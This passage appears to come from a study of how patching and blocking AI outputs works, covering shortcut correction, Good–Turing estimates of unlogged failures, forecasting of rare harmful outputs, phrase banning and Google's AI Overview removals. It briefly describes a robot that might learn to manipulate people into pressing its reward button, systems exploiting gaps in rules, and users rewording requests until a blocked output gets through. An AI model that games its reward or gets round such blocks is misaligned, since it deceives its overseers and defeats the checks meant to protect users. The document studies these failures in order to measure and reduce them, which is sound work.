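The object's weight is 4 throughout. In the second row, the car's shape and the background together outweighed a misleading object until the correction removed the background's contribution. The new error is still substitution, because the correction caused it, but the classifier has not searched for another shortcut. The worst total also improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this simple model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures.

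Alavi found the same pattern in a classifier of bird photographs that could use two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When the classifier learned to ignore only the background, accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the classifier learned to ignore both shortcuts.

### Learning from several patches

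Programmers could avoid endless patches if the system could work out what the patches have in common. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed this with the example of a cleaning robot that rushes its work and breaks a white vase. The programmers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that, it breaks a red one. Armstrong would give the robot these patches as examples and have it infer the general rule, which is presumably not to break vases.

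This would work for the next few vases in his story, which are mauve-turquoise and black. But the three patches fit the rules "don't break vases" and "don't break anything fragile" equally well. If the robot learns the first rule, it may break a glass bowl, and if it learns the second, it may refuse to crush empty bottles for recycling, which is over-blocking. The robot needs examples of other things that it must not break, and of things that it may, because more vases would fit both rules.

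A preference for simple rules would help with the vases, since "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. It can also lead the system to the wrong rule. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be the simplest explanation of its rewards. Armstrong hoped that a system might eventually learn to avoid one kind of harm, such as imprisoning small children, from patches for a very different kind. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

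Arbital expresses scepticism about rules learned from examples, because the examples are unlikely to cover everything people care about. A system that maximises its score can still exploit any gaps in the rule.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In another test, Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight shortcuts, and taught it to ignore four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so the network had not learned a general rule to ignore everything except the animal. But it had been given no written patches and no training in how to generalise from them. Castricato and colleagues' chatbots generalised better, as training them to avoid forbidden topics also helped with new topics.

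Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan a system may use, instead of the kinds it may not. For example, a cleaning robot might be allowed to sweep, dust and mop, but have to ask before doing anything else. It would then have to ask before using a new kind of plan that nobody had thought to forbid, but it would also have to ask about many harmless plans.

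## Suppressing outputs again and again

Arbital's programmers had no way to tell how many more patches they would need. A developer who logs failures can at least estimate how much is missing from the log.

### Failures that are not on the list

Suppose a developer has logged 200 failures of a chatbot and sorted them into kinds, such as inventing a discount or giving the wrong opening hours. Some kinds occur many times, but 90 occur only once. The developer wants to know the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds not yet observed. As a share of all failures, it is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

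Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a simple estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures seen = 90 / 200 = 45%

This works because any failure in the log could have arrived last. A failure that arrived last would be new only if no other failure in the log was of the same kind. That is true of 90 of the 200 failures, so the latest failure is new about 45% of the time.

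If the developer now blocks every kind of failure in the log, and nothing replaces the blocked outputs, the chatbot will still fail about 45% as often as before. All the remaining failures will be kinds the developer has never seen.

The estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for its error, where *N* is the number of observations and γ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails:

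error ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

With 200 failures and a 5% risk, the formula allows an error of up to 36 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 2,600 failures. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible mixture of common and rare kinds.

Software testers have a similar problem. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail, and a week without a failure doesn't prove that the software has no bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. Böhme argues that the rare kinds a tester has already found are the best evidence about the undiscovered ones, which are probably even rarer. In his tests on six open-source programs, which took 8.2 months of computing in total, the estimates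 had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer produced more inputs.

### Common kinds and long tails

How much another block helps depends on how the failures are distributed among different kinds. The table compares two invented logs of 200 failures. One chatbot has a few common kinds of failure, and the other has many rare kinds, including 90 that occurred only once.

| Kinds of failure | Few common kinds: blocks needed | Share of failures removed | Long tail: blocks needed | Share of failures removed |
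|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged three or more times | 6 | 94.5% | 14 | 23% |
| Logged twice | 2 | 1.5% | 20 | 12% |
| Logged once | 4 | 2% | 90 | 20% |
| Not in the log | – | 0% (2% remain) | – | 0% (45% remain) |

The shares come from the same reasoning as the missing mass. In the long-tail log, the 90 kinds of failure that occurred once make up 45% of the entries but only about 20% of future failures. We can check this by removing one failure from the log at random and treating it as the next failure. Its kind occurs exactly once among the remaining entries if it occurs twice in the full log. Twenty kinds occur twice, so this is true of 40 of the 200 failures.

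For the first chatbot, six blocks nearly solve the problem. For the second, each of the first 14 blocks removes about 1.6% of failures on average, each of the next 20 removes 0.6%, and each of the last 90 removes 0.2%. If every block also removes a similar number of acceptable answers, the last 90 remove more than six times as many acceptable answers as the first 14, but slightly fewer failures.

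The developer could keep logging until the missing mass is small. How long this takes also depends on the tail. If each kind of failure is half as likely as the one before, doubling the number of logged failures halves the missing mass. If the probabilities fall more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, halving the missing mass takes about four times as many logged failures.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) concerns relative error, meaning how many times too high or too low an estimate is. The Good–Turing method has low relative error when the distribution has a long tail, with rare kinds making up a large share of the total, but not when the probabilities fall as quickly as in the halving example. There, the missing mass after 200 failures averages about 0.7%, yet roughly one log in five would contain no kind that occurred exactly once, giving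 an estimate of zero. The paper proves that no other method can give accurate relative estimates for every distribution. A developer can therefore learn that the missing mass is small without being able to tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Rare kinds are also harder to block well, because one example may not show which outputs belong to the kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to cover everything seen fewer than a chosen number of times. In the long-tail log, about 83% of future failures would be of kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each kind by its consequences, so that a rare but dangerous failure counts for more than a common but trivial one.

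### When the log is misleading

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the log is a random sample of failures and that the system stays the same. Neither is likely if the log consists of complaints.

Users tend to report failures that are funny or alarming, and one report can prompt many more. Suppose a failure already in the log goes viral and 300 people report it again. The log now has 500 entries but still only 90 kinds of failure that occurred once, so the estimate falls from 45% to 18% even though the chatbot is as unreliable as before. Testers who look for new problems can cause the opposite error, because they stop reporting a failure once they know about it. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for a fuzzer that used earlier results to choose its next inputs, but complaints from the public may be biased in many other ways.

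The result also depends on what counts as one kind. "Gives a wrong dose" might be a single kind, or there might be one for every drug. Pal and colleagues show this with 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting them by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement as well gave 78. With each finer division, more of the recordings belonged to kinds with few examples. For a log of failures, it is sensible to count as one kind all the failures that one block could realistically cover. If a developer changes the definition halfway through, the earlier and later estimates can't be compared.

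If a block removes one kind of failure by showing no answer, the other kinds keep their relative frequencies. But if the system substitutes another output, the old log of failures no longer represents how the system behaves. Model updates and changes in what users ask also make the log outdated, so the developer needs a fresh sample after each important change.

### Forecasting a failure before it happens

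Good–Turing estimates the chance of an unknown kind of failure. A developer may instead want to know whether a particular failure will happen once millions of people use the system. For example, 1,000 test queries may all get acceptable answers after a block, but this doesn't show whether the failure will occur in the next million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the undesired behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually look safe if a tester runs it once, but its probability still helps estimate the risk. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

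These highest values tended to follow a regular pattern. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Each tenfold increase in *n* tends to shrink −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger *n*.

In an invented example, the figure is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the following forecast:

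| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some of the others were very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

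Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up over many queries, even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

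A developer could use these probabilities to compare blocks that all show no failures in an ordinary test. But the method measures only the behaviour the developer specifies, so it can't detect a different one that takes its place. It also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, whereas people who want the blocked output may reword their requests until one works. Jones and colleagues did not study this kind of rewording, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

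### Removing thousands of overused phrases

In 2026, Paech and colleagues presented Antislop, a study of repetitive writing, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The study tests what happens as a list of blocked outputs grows into the thousands. "Slop" means words and phrases that models use so often that readers recognise the text as machine-written.

To find them, the team has a model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. The software removes very common words such as "the" and then counts single words and sequences of two or three words. For each one it calculates:

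overuse ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The human text comes from general word-frequency data, stories on Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human writing. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", shortened from phrases such as "her heart hammered against her ribs", was about 1,200 times as common.

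Many models overuse the same words. Paech and colleagues listed the most overused words of 67 models, and "flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists. But the lists differ between model families and would differ for business reports, so a developer needs a new list for each model and type of writing.

The Antislop sampler checks the model's text against the list during generation. When it finds a banned pattern, it goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. In the earlier "New York" example, it would return to the point before "New", so the model could still write "Washington".

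The ban can be partial. The sampler multiplies the first token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. In one worked example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. At a strength of 0.2, its probability drops from 99% to 0.99%. The next most likely word is "mural" at 0.05%, but the sampler excludes words less than a tenth as likely as the leading word. That leaves "tapestry" as the only option, so the sampler allows it. In the team's tests, a strength of 0.4 suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories and still allowed them when they were specifically requested in the prompt.

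At full strength, the sampler kept every banned phrase out of the stories, even with a list of 8,000, and the stories scored slightly higher for quality than those written without a ban. But going back so often slowed the system down. With 1,000 banned phrases, it produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so a story took about 3 times as long to write. With 8,000, it produced 96% fewer, and a story took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst-case figures, partly because few applications need such long lists.

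Banning the first token of every listed phrase did far worse, for the reason explained earlier with the "catatonic" example. Paech and colleagues call this method unusable at 2,000 patterns. With 8,000 patterns banned, the quality score was 28 out of 100, compared with 67.8 with no ban, and the stories contained spelling errors, repetition and incoherent passages.

### Training towards several replacements

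To avoid the delay, the team also trained models not to begin the banned phrases. Every time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the token that began the phrase and the plausible alternatives. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

The training method, final-token preference optimisation (FTPO), raises the alternatives relative to the rejected token. For each alternative, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let *m* be a margin that the developer chooses. The loss for that alternative is

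log(1 + exp(*m* − Δ))

with a weight of (*m* − Δ)/*m*, limited to the range from 0 to 1. FTPO then takes the weighted average over all the alternatives. With the default margin of 2, an alternative has full weight while it is less likely than the rejected token, half weight when its logit is 1 higher, and no weight once it is 2 higher. The training signal for that alternative then stops.

An alternative whose logit is 2 higher than the rejected token's is about 7.4 times as likely. If all four other names have that lead over "Elara", it has only about a 3% share of the five names' combined probability, and no single name has to replace it.

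FTPO adds two penalties that keep the logits near their original values. The first covers the rejected token and its alternatives and applies only beyond a small change, while the second covers the rest of the vocabulary and applies to any change. This limits the side effects described earlier for DPO, which trains towards one replacement at a time and doesn't stop at a margin.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both methods on the same kind of data and tested each version on 1,000 new story prompts. GPT-5 scored the writing quality. Lexical diversity combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

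| Method | Banned patterns | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO suppressed the banned patterns almost equally well at all three list lengths, but diversity fell from 91 to 74. In a separate test with stories of about 30,000 tokens, the DPO version with 8,000 banned patterns scored 26.9, compared with 51.3 for the original model and 52.3 for the FTPO version.

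FTPO kept the quality of the writing but became less effective with the longest list, possibly because it had too few training examples per pattern. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow at most 12,000 examples, or six per pattern. With the same limit, 8,000 patterns would have 1.5 each.

The method also worked less well on Llama-3.3-70B than on Mistral-Small. With a list of 1,000 patterns, it reduced banned patterns by 66% in Llama and 89% in Mistral. Llama was more prone to repetition after this kind of training, so the team changed only its final layer.

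Another test shows why a high suppression rate can be a bad sign. With the default settings, FTPO reduced banned patterns by 85% and left writing quality unchanged. When the team effectively removed the margin, the reduction rose to 98%, but quality fell from 68 to 20. The model had begun repeating single words and was barely writing stories, so it rarely used the banned phrases.

### Banning what comes next

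New phrases can become overused after a ban, so the released software can repeat the whole process. It first generates stories without a ban and adds the overused phrases to the ban list. It then generates new stories with the sampler switched on, checks them for overused phrases and can add these to the list too. According to a comment in the settings file, further rounds catch slop that "emerges after the initial set is banned", and two rounds are enough to catch most of it.

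Paech and colleagues do not report how many new phrases became overused after each round, so there is no published evidence for that claim. The 2,000-pattern experiment doesn't test it either, because it takes 1,000 single words and 1,000 longer sequences from the first round and adds none from later rounds.

An invented example shows why these counts matter. Suppose a model chooses a princess's name with the probabilities in the first column, and a developer bans the most common name after each round.

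| Name | No ban | After one ban | After two bans | After three bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lyra | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Seraphina | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Maren | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Many rarer names | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

After every round, the banned names are gone, but half of all princesses still share one name. The bans have increased the share of rarer names from 5% to 50%, and a fourth ban would leave only those. This long tail of rarer names gives the model more acceptable choices, whereas a long tail of factual errors makes the list of outputs to ban endless. If the model could produce only four names, a fourth ban would leave it with none.

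The published results contain some indirect evidence about replacement phrases. Lexical diversity would probably fall if the model began to overuse a few new phrases, and with FTPO it fell by at most 5%. Paech and colleagues also made a new list of overused phrases for a Gemma model trained with FTPO. By their measure, this list was closer to the lists for human writers than any other model's was. But the measure compares the order of phrases on the lists, so it doesn't show how heavily the model overused them.

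The quality scores are weaker evidence because language models assigned them. Many models overuse the same phrases, so a model acting as judge may not give a lower score when one cliché replaces another. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with human readers.

A developer who repeats the process also needs a rule for when to stop. A ranked list always has a top 2,000, even if no phrase on it is noticeably overused. If the list includes only phrases above a fixed limit, such as ten times the human frequency, it can eventually be empty, and the developer can stop there.

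### What to record after each block

The most useful record is the on/off test, which counts every undesired output on a random sample of all requests, with the block on and then off. The table shows two possible results for a block that works equally well on its target in both cases.

| Undesired outputs per 10,000 | Block off | Block on: progress | Block on: substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted kind, including reworded cases | 40 | 2 | 2 |
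| Other kinds already in the log | 60 | 61 | 85 |
| Kinds not in the log | 20 | 19 | 31 |
| Total | 120 | 82 | 118 |

If the kinds of bad output differ in severity, the developer should also add up their harm scores. The developer should separately count the acceptable answers that the system no longer gives, and measure quality and speed. For written style, the developer should recalculate the overuse ratios for the whole vocabulary, including phrases that were not on the list.

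Small side effects can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a system produces 120 undesired outputs per 10,000, and each block adds three more. A test comparing 10,000 outputs with one block and 10,000 without it would almost certainly miss the increase. Twenty blocks would add 60, which the same test would usually detect if the developer had kept a version without any of the blocks. Developers can also switch off old blocks one at a time to see which are no longer useful.

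Finally, the developer should record how many outputs people checked, not only how many failures they found. Suppose 100,000 checked outputs contained the original 200 failures, 90 of which were each the only one of their kind. A new block then causes 100 extra failures, all of one kind, in the same number of outputs. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 90/200, or 45%, to 90/300, or 30%, which looks like progress even though the chatbot now fails more often. Dividing by the number of outputs instead shows that the chance of an output containing an unknown kind of failure is still about 90 in 100,000, while the overall failure rate has risen from 200 to 300 in 100,000.

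## Removing AI search answers query by query

A developer who controls a model can run on/off tests and keep a log of failures, but a search company often learns about a bad answer from a screenshot or a newspaper. Its quickest fix is to stop answering that query. Search engines removed single outputs this way long before they used language models to write answers.

### Suggestions that move up

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query as the user types. The search engine gathers completions that other people have searched for, ranks them by popularity and other signals, and shows the top few. If the company deletes one of those suggestions, the next in rank can take its place.

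Suppose a search engine shows four suggestions, and the ones it ranks second and fifth are offensive. If the company deletes the second, the fifth moves up into the list, and users still see one offensive suggestion. This substitution doesn't involve chance, because the fifth suggestion goes from never appearing to always appearing. The company can prevent it by checking lower-ranked suggestions before deleting any, or by showing only the remaining three.

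In December 2016, Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that Google suggested "evil" to complete the searches "are jews" and "are women". Google removed both suggestions within days. Only Google had the earlier ranking needed to check whether the removals moved other objectionable suggestions up.

Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, described the procedure in a 2020 post, *How Google autocomplete predictions are generated*. Automated systems try to keep out predictions that break Google's policies, such as hateful or sexually explicit ones. When one gets through, staff remove it along with "closely-related variations". Users can still type the whole query and search for it.

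Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared how Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo completed queries about social groups. The engines heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples. They moderated suggestions about age and gender much less, and some of these still contained derogatory stereotypes. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated more than Yahoo.

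Moderation was weak for gender, even though "are women evil" had made headlines seven years earlier. Removing that suggestion and its close variants evidently did not lead to equally strict treatment of other suggestions about women. The audit didn't track rankings over time, so it can't show whether any of the remaining stereotypes had moved up after a removal.

### What a filter on AI answers matches

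AI search has no second-ranked answer to show when one is blocked. If a query matches the list of blocked queries, the system skips the summary and shows the ordinary results. Users may not notice that the summary is missing. In seven of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran, the message saying that no overview was available was in a hidden part of the page.

Google doesn't publish how it matches queries, so the table shows how three possible filters would treat four queries if the first one were on the list.

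| Query | Exact wording only | Same main words in any order | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is the normal range for liver blood tests | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| liver blood tests normal range | Answered | Blocked | Blocked |
| lft reference range | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| how should I prepare for liver blood tests | Answered | Answered | Possibly blocked |

"LFT" stands for liver function test, so the third query means much the same as the first, though the only important word they share is "range". A filter that compares meanings can catch it, but the operator has to set a threshold for how similar a query must be to get blocked. A loose threshold may also block the fourth query, whose answer could be good.

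Whichever filter the operator chooses, the pages behind the bad answer stay in the search index and the model's parameters stay the same. Any unlisted query that retrieves those pages can produce the same answer. The filter may not check every relevant query, because Google's system also runs related searches of its own. Someone who describes their test results in a long question might still get the blocked ranges because the system looked them up while preparing its answer.

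For the same reason, a per-query filter can't directly cause a new error on an unrelated query, but it can have indirect effects. Users who get no summary may reword the question or turn to another AI tool, and news coverage of a removal adds pages to the web that the system may later retrieve.

### Glue and rocks, May 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to all users in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing an overview, taken from an old joke on Reddit, that recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Another, taken from the satirical newspaper The Onion, recommended eating one small rock a day.

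On 24 May, Kylie Robison reported in The Verge that Google was racing to disable overviews by hand for the queries in these posts. Google told her it was removing overviews for certain queries under its content policies and using the examples to develop broader improvements.

Meanwhile, users kept finding other errors. When the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked how many Muslims had been president of the United States, the overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. A filter on questions about pizza can't make that answer more likely, so this was an existing error that she had discovered. The jokes had sent many people looking for more errors. Google complained that some of the screenshots they shared were doctored, and some were.

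The glue advice reappeared in June, when The Verge reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza produced an overview recommending an eighth of a cup. The overview cited a Business Insider article by Katie Notopoulos, who had made and eaten a glue pizza because of the original answer. Blocking the first query did not stop the system from answering a differently worded one, or from citing an article that existed only because the first answer had become famous.

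Google played down the scale of the problem, saying it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview. That figure is not an error rate, because an answer can be false or absurd without breaking a content policy. Google also announced changes that applied across all queries.

### Liver blood tests, January 2026

In early January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into health advice in AI Overviews. One example was the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that the overview gave numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts told the Guardian that seriously ill people might wrongly conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

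About a week later, the Guardian found that Google had removed the overviews for that question and for the same question about "liver function tests". But searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still brought up overviews, which Google said it was reviewing.

This was recurrence, because the remaining overviews had the same fault that had led to the removals. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said they listed tests in bold, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader's own test. She said they also didn't warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results.

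TechCrunch tried the variants a few hours after the Guardian's article appeared and got no overviews, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. Google had probably extended the block, because journalists had seen overviews for the same phrases very recently and had told Google about them. Without that history, a missing overview would usually be weak evidence of a block, particularly for a short query. In Xu and colleagues' data, searches that began with "what" got an overview 60.6% of the time, but three-word searches that weren't questions got one only 12.6% of the time.

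Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* reports that users could still put the blocked queries to Google's AI Mode. If AI Mode gave the same ranges without the context, the error would have recurred through another product. If it made a different mistake, and users saw that mistake only because the overview was gone, the removal would have caused substitution. Determining whether either happened would require a record of what AI Mode wrote and how many people clicked through to it.

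For some searches, the top ordinary result was now the Guardian's article about the removal. This probably helped users, because the article explained why the numbers could mislead. But coverage of an error can also contribute to the next one, as it did with the glue pizza.

The same investigation had found other bad answers. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which Mathur (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, describes as the opposite of what doctors often recommend. The Guardian found this answer before Google removed the liver answers, so the removal can't have caused it.

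The table classifies the events from both years.

| Event | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer about Muslim presidents, May 2024 | Discovery |
| Glue advice under a reworded query, June 2024 | Recurrence |
| Liver ranges under "lft reference range", January 2026 | Recurrence |
| Pancreatic cancer advice, January 2026 | Already known before the block |
| AI Mode on the blocked liver queries | Recurrence or substitution possible, depending on its answers |

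None of these is a clear case of substitution, as one would expect from a filter that withholds the answer without changing the rest of the system.

### Google's position and the charity's objection

Google would not comment on individual removals. It told the Guardian that it makes "broad improvements" when overviews miss context and takes action under its policies where appropriate. A team of its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information in many of them "was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google left overviews on cancer and mental health in place, saying they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

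The clinicians may well be right about the numbers. A range can match a hospital's website and still mislead a reader whose own laboratory uses a different one. Checking each claim in the overview against its source would therefore not have caught the problem, because the harm came from what the overview left out.

Hebditch called the removals "excellent news" but criticised the process as "nit-picking a single search result". She said Google could switch off the overview for one query without dealing with the larger problem of AI Overviews for health. By November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK, had signed an open letter to the British minister for AI, together with Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others. The letter called for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

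### How much a few removals leave in place

Two studies from 2026 show how many answers this kind of removal would have to cover. Neither compared results before and after a block, so they can't show whether Google's removals had side effects.

Xu and colleagues ran trending searches, about half of which were about sport. The share that produced an AI overview ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Even among queries that weren't questions, longer ones got overviews more often, with the rate rising from 9.9% for single words to 38.7% for six words or more. People who describe a problem in detail are therefore more likely to get an AI answer, and their wording is the hardest to list in advance.

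The cited pages directly contradicted 2.7% of the claims in the overviews, or about one contradicted claim for every three overviews. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A language model made these judgements, but human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

Better sources alone may not fix this, because Xu and colleagues found that source quality and the accuracy of the summary were largely independent. They rated websites on a scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public assessments of news sites. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same search page. The comparison is incomplete because only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results had a rating, with social media and company websites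 often missing. Google kept the cancer overviews because they linked to reputable pages, but such a link doesn't guarantee that the overview reflects what the page says.

The topics on which Google shows fewer overviews were not clearly safer either. Across the 19 topics, the share of unsupported claims had no statistically significant relationship with how often overviews appeared (a correlation of 0.31). With so few topics, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

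The citations also have a long tail. More than half of the websites in the overviews, 4,199 of 7,466, were cited only once in the study. There were about 61,000 citations in total, so by the Good–Turing estimate from the previous section, roughly 7% of future citations would go to a website not yet seen. An operator who tried to block bad sources one by one would therefore face the same problem as one who tried to block queries.

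The study included only 278 health searches. For a later study focused on health, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in mid-September 2026, eight months after the liver removals. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. For each question, doctors wrote what a good answer should and shouldn't contain.

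An AI overview appeared for 96.4% of the HealthBench questions, which were detailed medical questions, half of them more than 31 words long. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 26.6% of health searches, but they used trending searches, which were often only a few words long.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. The liver ranges were also incomplete. For some questions, the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer must avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the overviews. In a sample of 3,000 gradings by doctors, it agreed with them slightly more closely than they agreed with each other.

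Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, far below the 89.0% in Xu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions and tested support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues apparently looked only at the pages attached to each statement. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

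The two studies also had conflicting results on the quality of sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria for health websites, such as naming a qualified author. Xu and colleagues found the reverse using ratings designed for news. The health criteria are more relevant to medical questions, but they measure how a page is presented, so a page can meet them all and still be wrong.

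Of the overviews on low-risk questions, 6.4% had no sources, compared with 17.6% of those on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies. Agnoli and colleagues assigned the risk levels themselves, based on the type of question. Google can't defend the overviews without sources by pointing to the quality of the linked pages.

A company that waits for complaints will hear about only a small fraction of such answers. Many people read the answers to the Guardian's two liver questions, but a 40-word description of someone's symptoms may never be worded the same way twice. A filter that blocks that description protects nobody else unless it also matches other people's wording.

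### A court order against claims instead of queries

Munich Regional Court I (2026), by contrast, ordered Google to stop making certain claims in AI Overviews and did not tie the order to a particular search.

The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. On 20 January, a search for the publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "fraud scheme", produced an overview that described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the alleged fraud and included advice for readers on what to do. A search on 26 January produced a similar text. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested this query to people who typed the company's name.

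The court found that the overviews had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. Blocking bad sources would not have helped, because the false connection appeared only in the overviews.

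The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed them to an online form, which they then used. The plaintiffs said a search on 10 February still gave a similar overview. This doesn't count as recurrence, since there is no sign Google had blocked anything by then. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

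Later searches produced different texts, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning revision. In this case, the replacement was better than the original output.

Google argued that the matter was closed because the old text no longer appeared and there was no risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and nothing prevented its algorithms from generating them again. More generally, an output may stop appearing because it was blocked or because the system happened to change, and only a block gives any reason to expect it not to return.

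The judges also considered when a search company becomes liable. Google said it should be treated like an ordinary search engine, which in Germany must act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Under that standard, removing reported answers one at a time would usually be enough. The court held that an overview is Google's own content, because Google's system evaluates material from several websites and combines it into new statements. Only Google can check those statements against their source pages.

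The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have had no effective remedy against anyone. The court rejected Google's argument that users can follow the links and check for themselves too, because a reader can understand the overview without doing so.

The order lists the forbidden claims, including that the publisher lures customers into subscription traps or often changes its name to avoid identification. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court rejected a few of the publishers' requests and made Google pay 80% of the legal costs.

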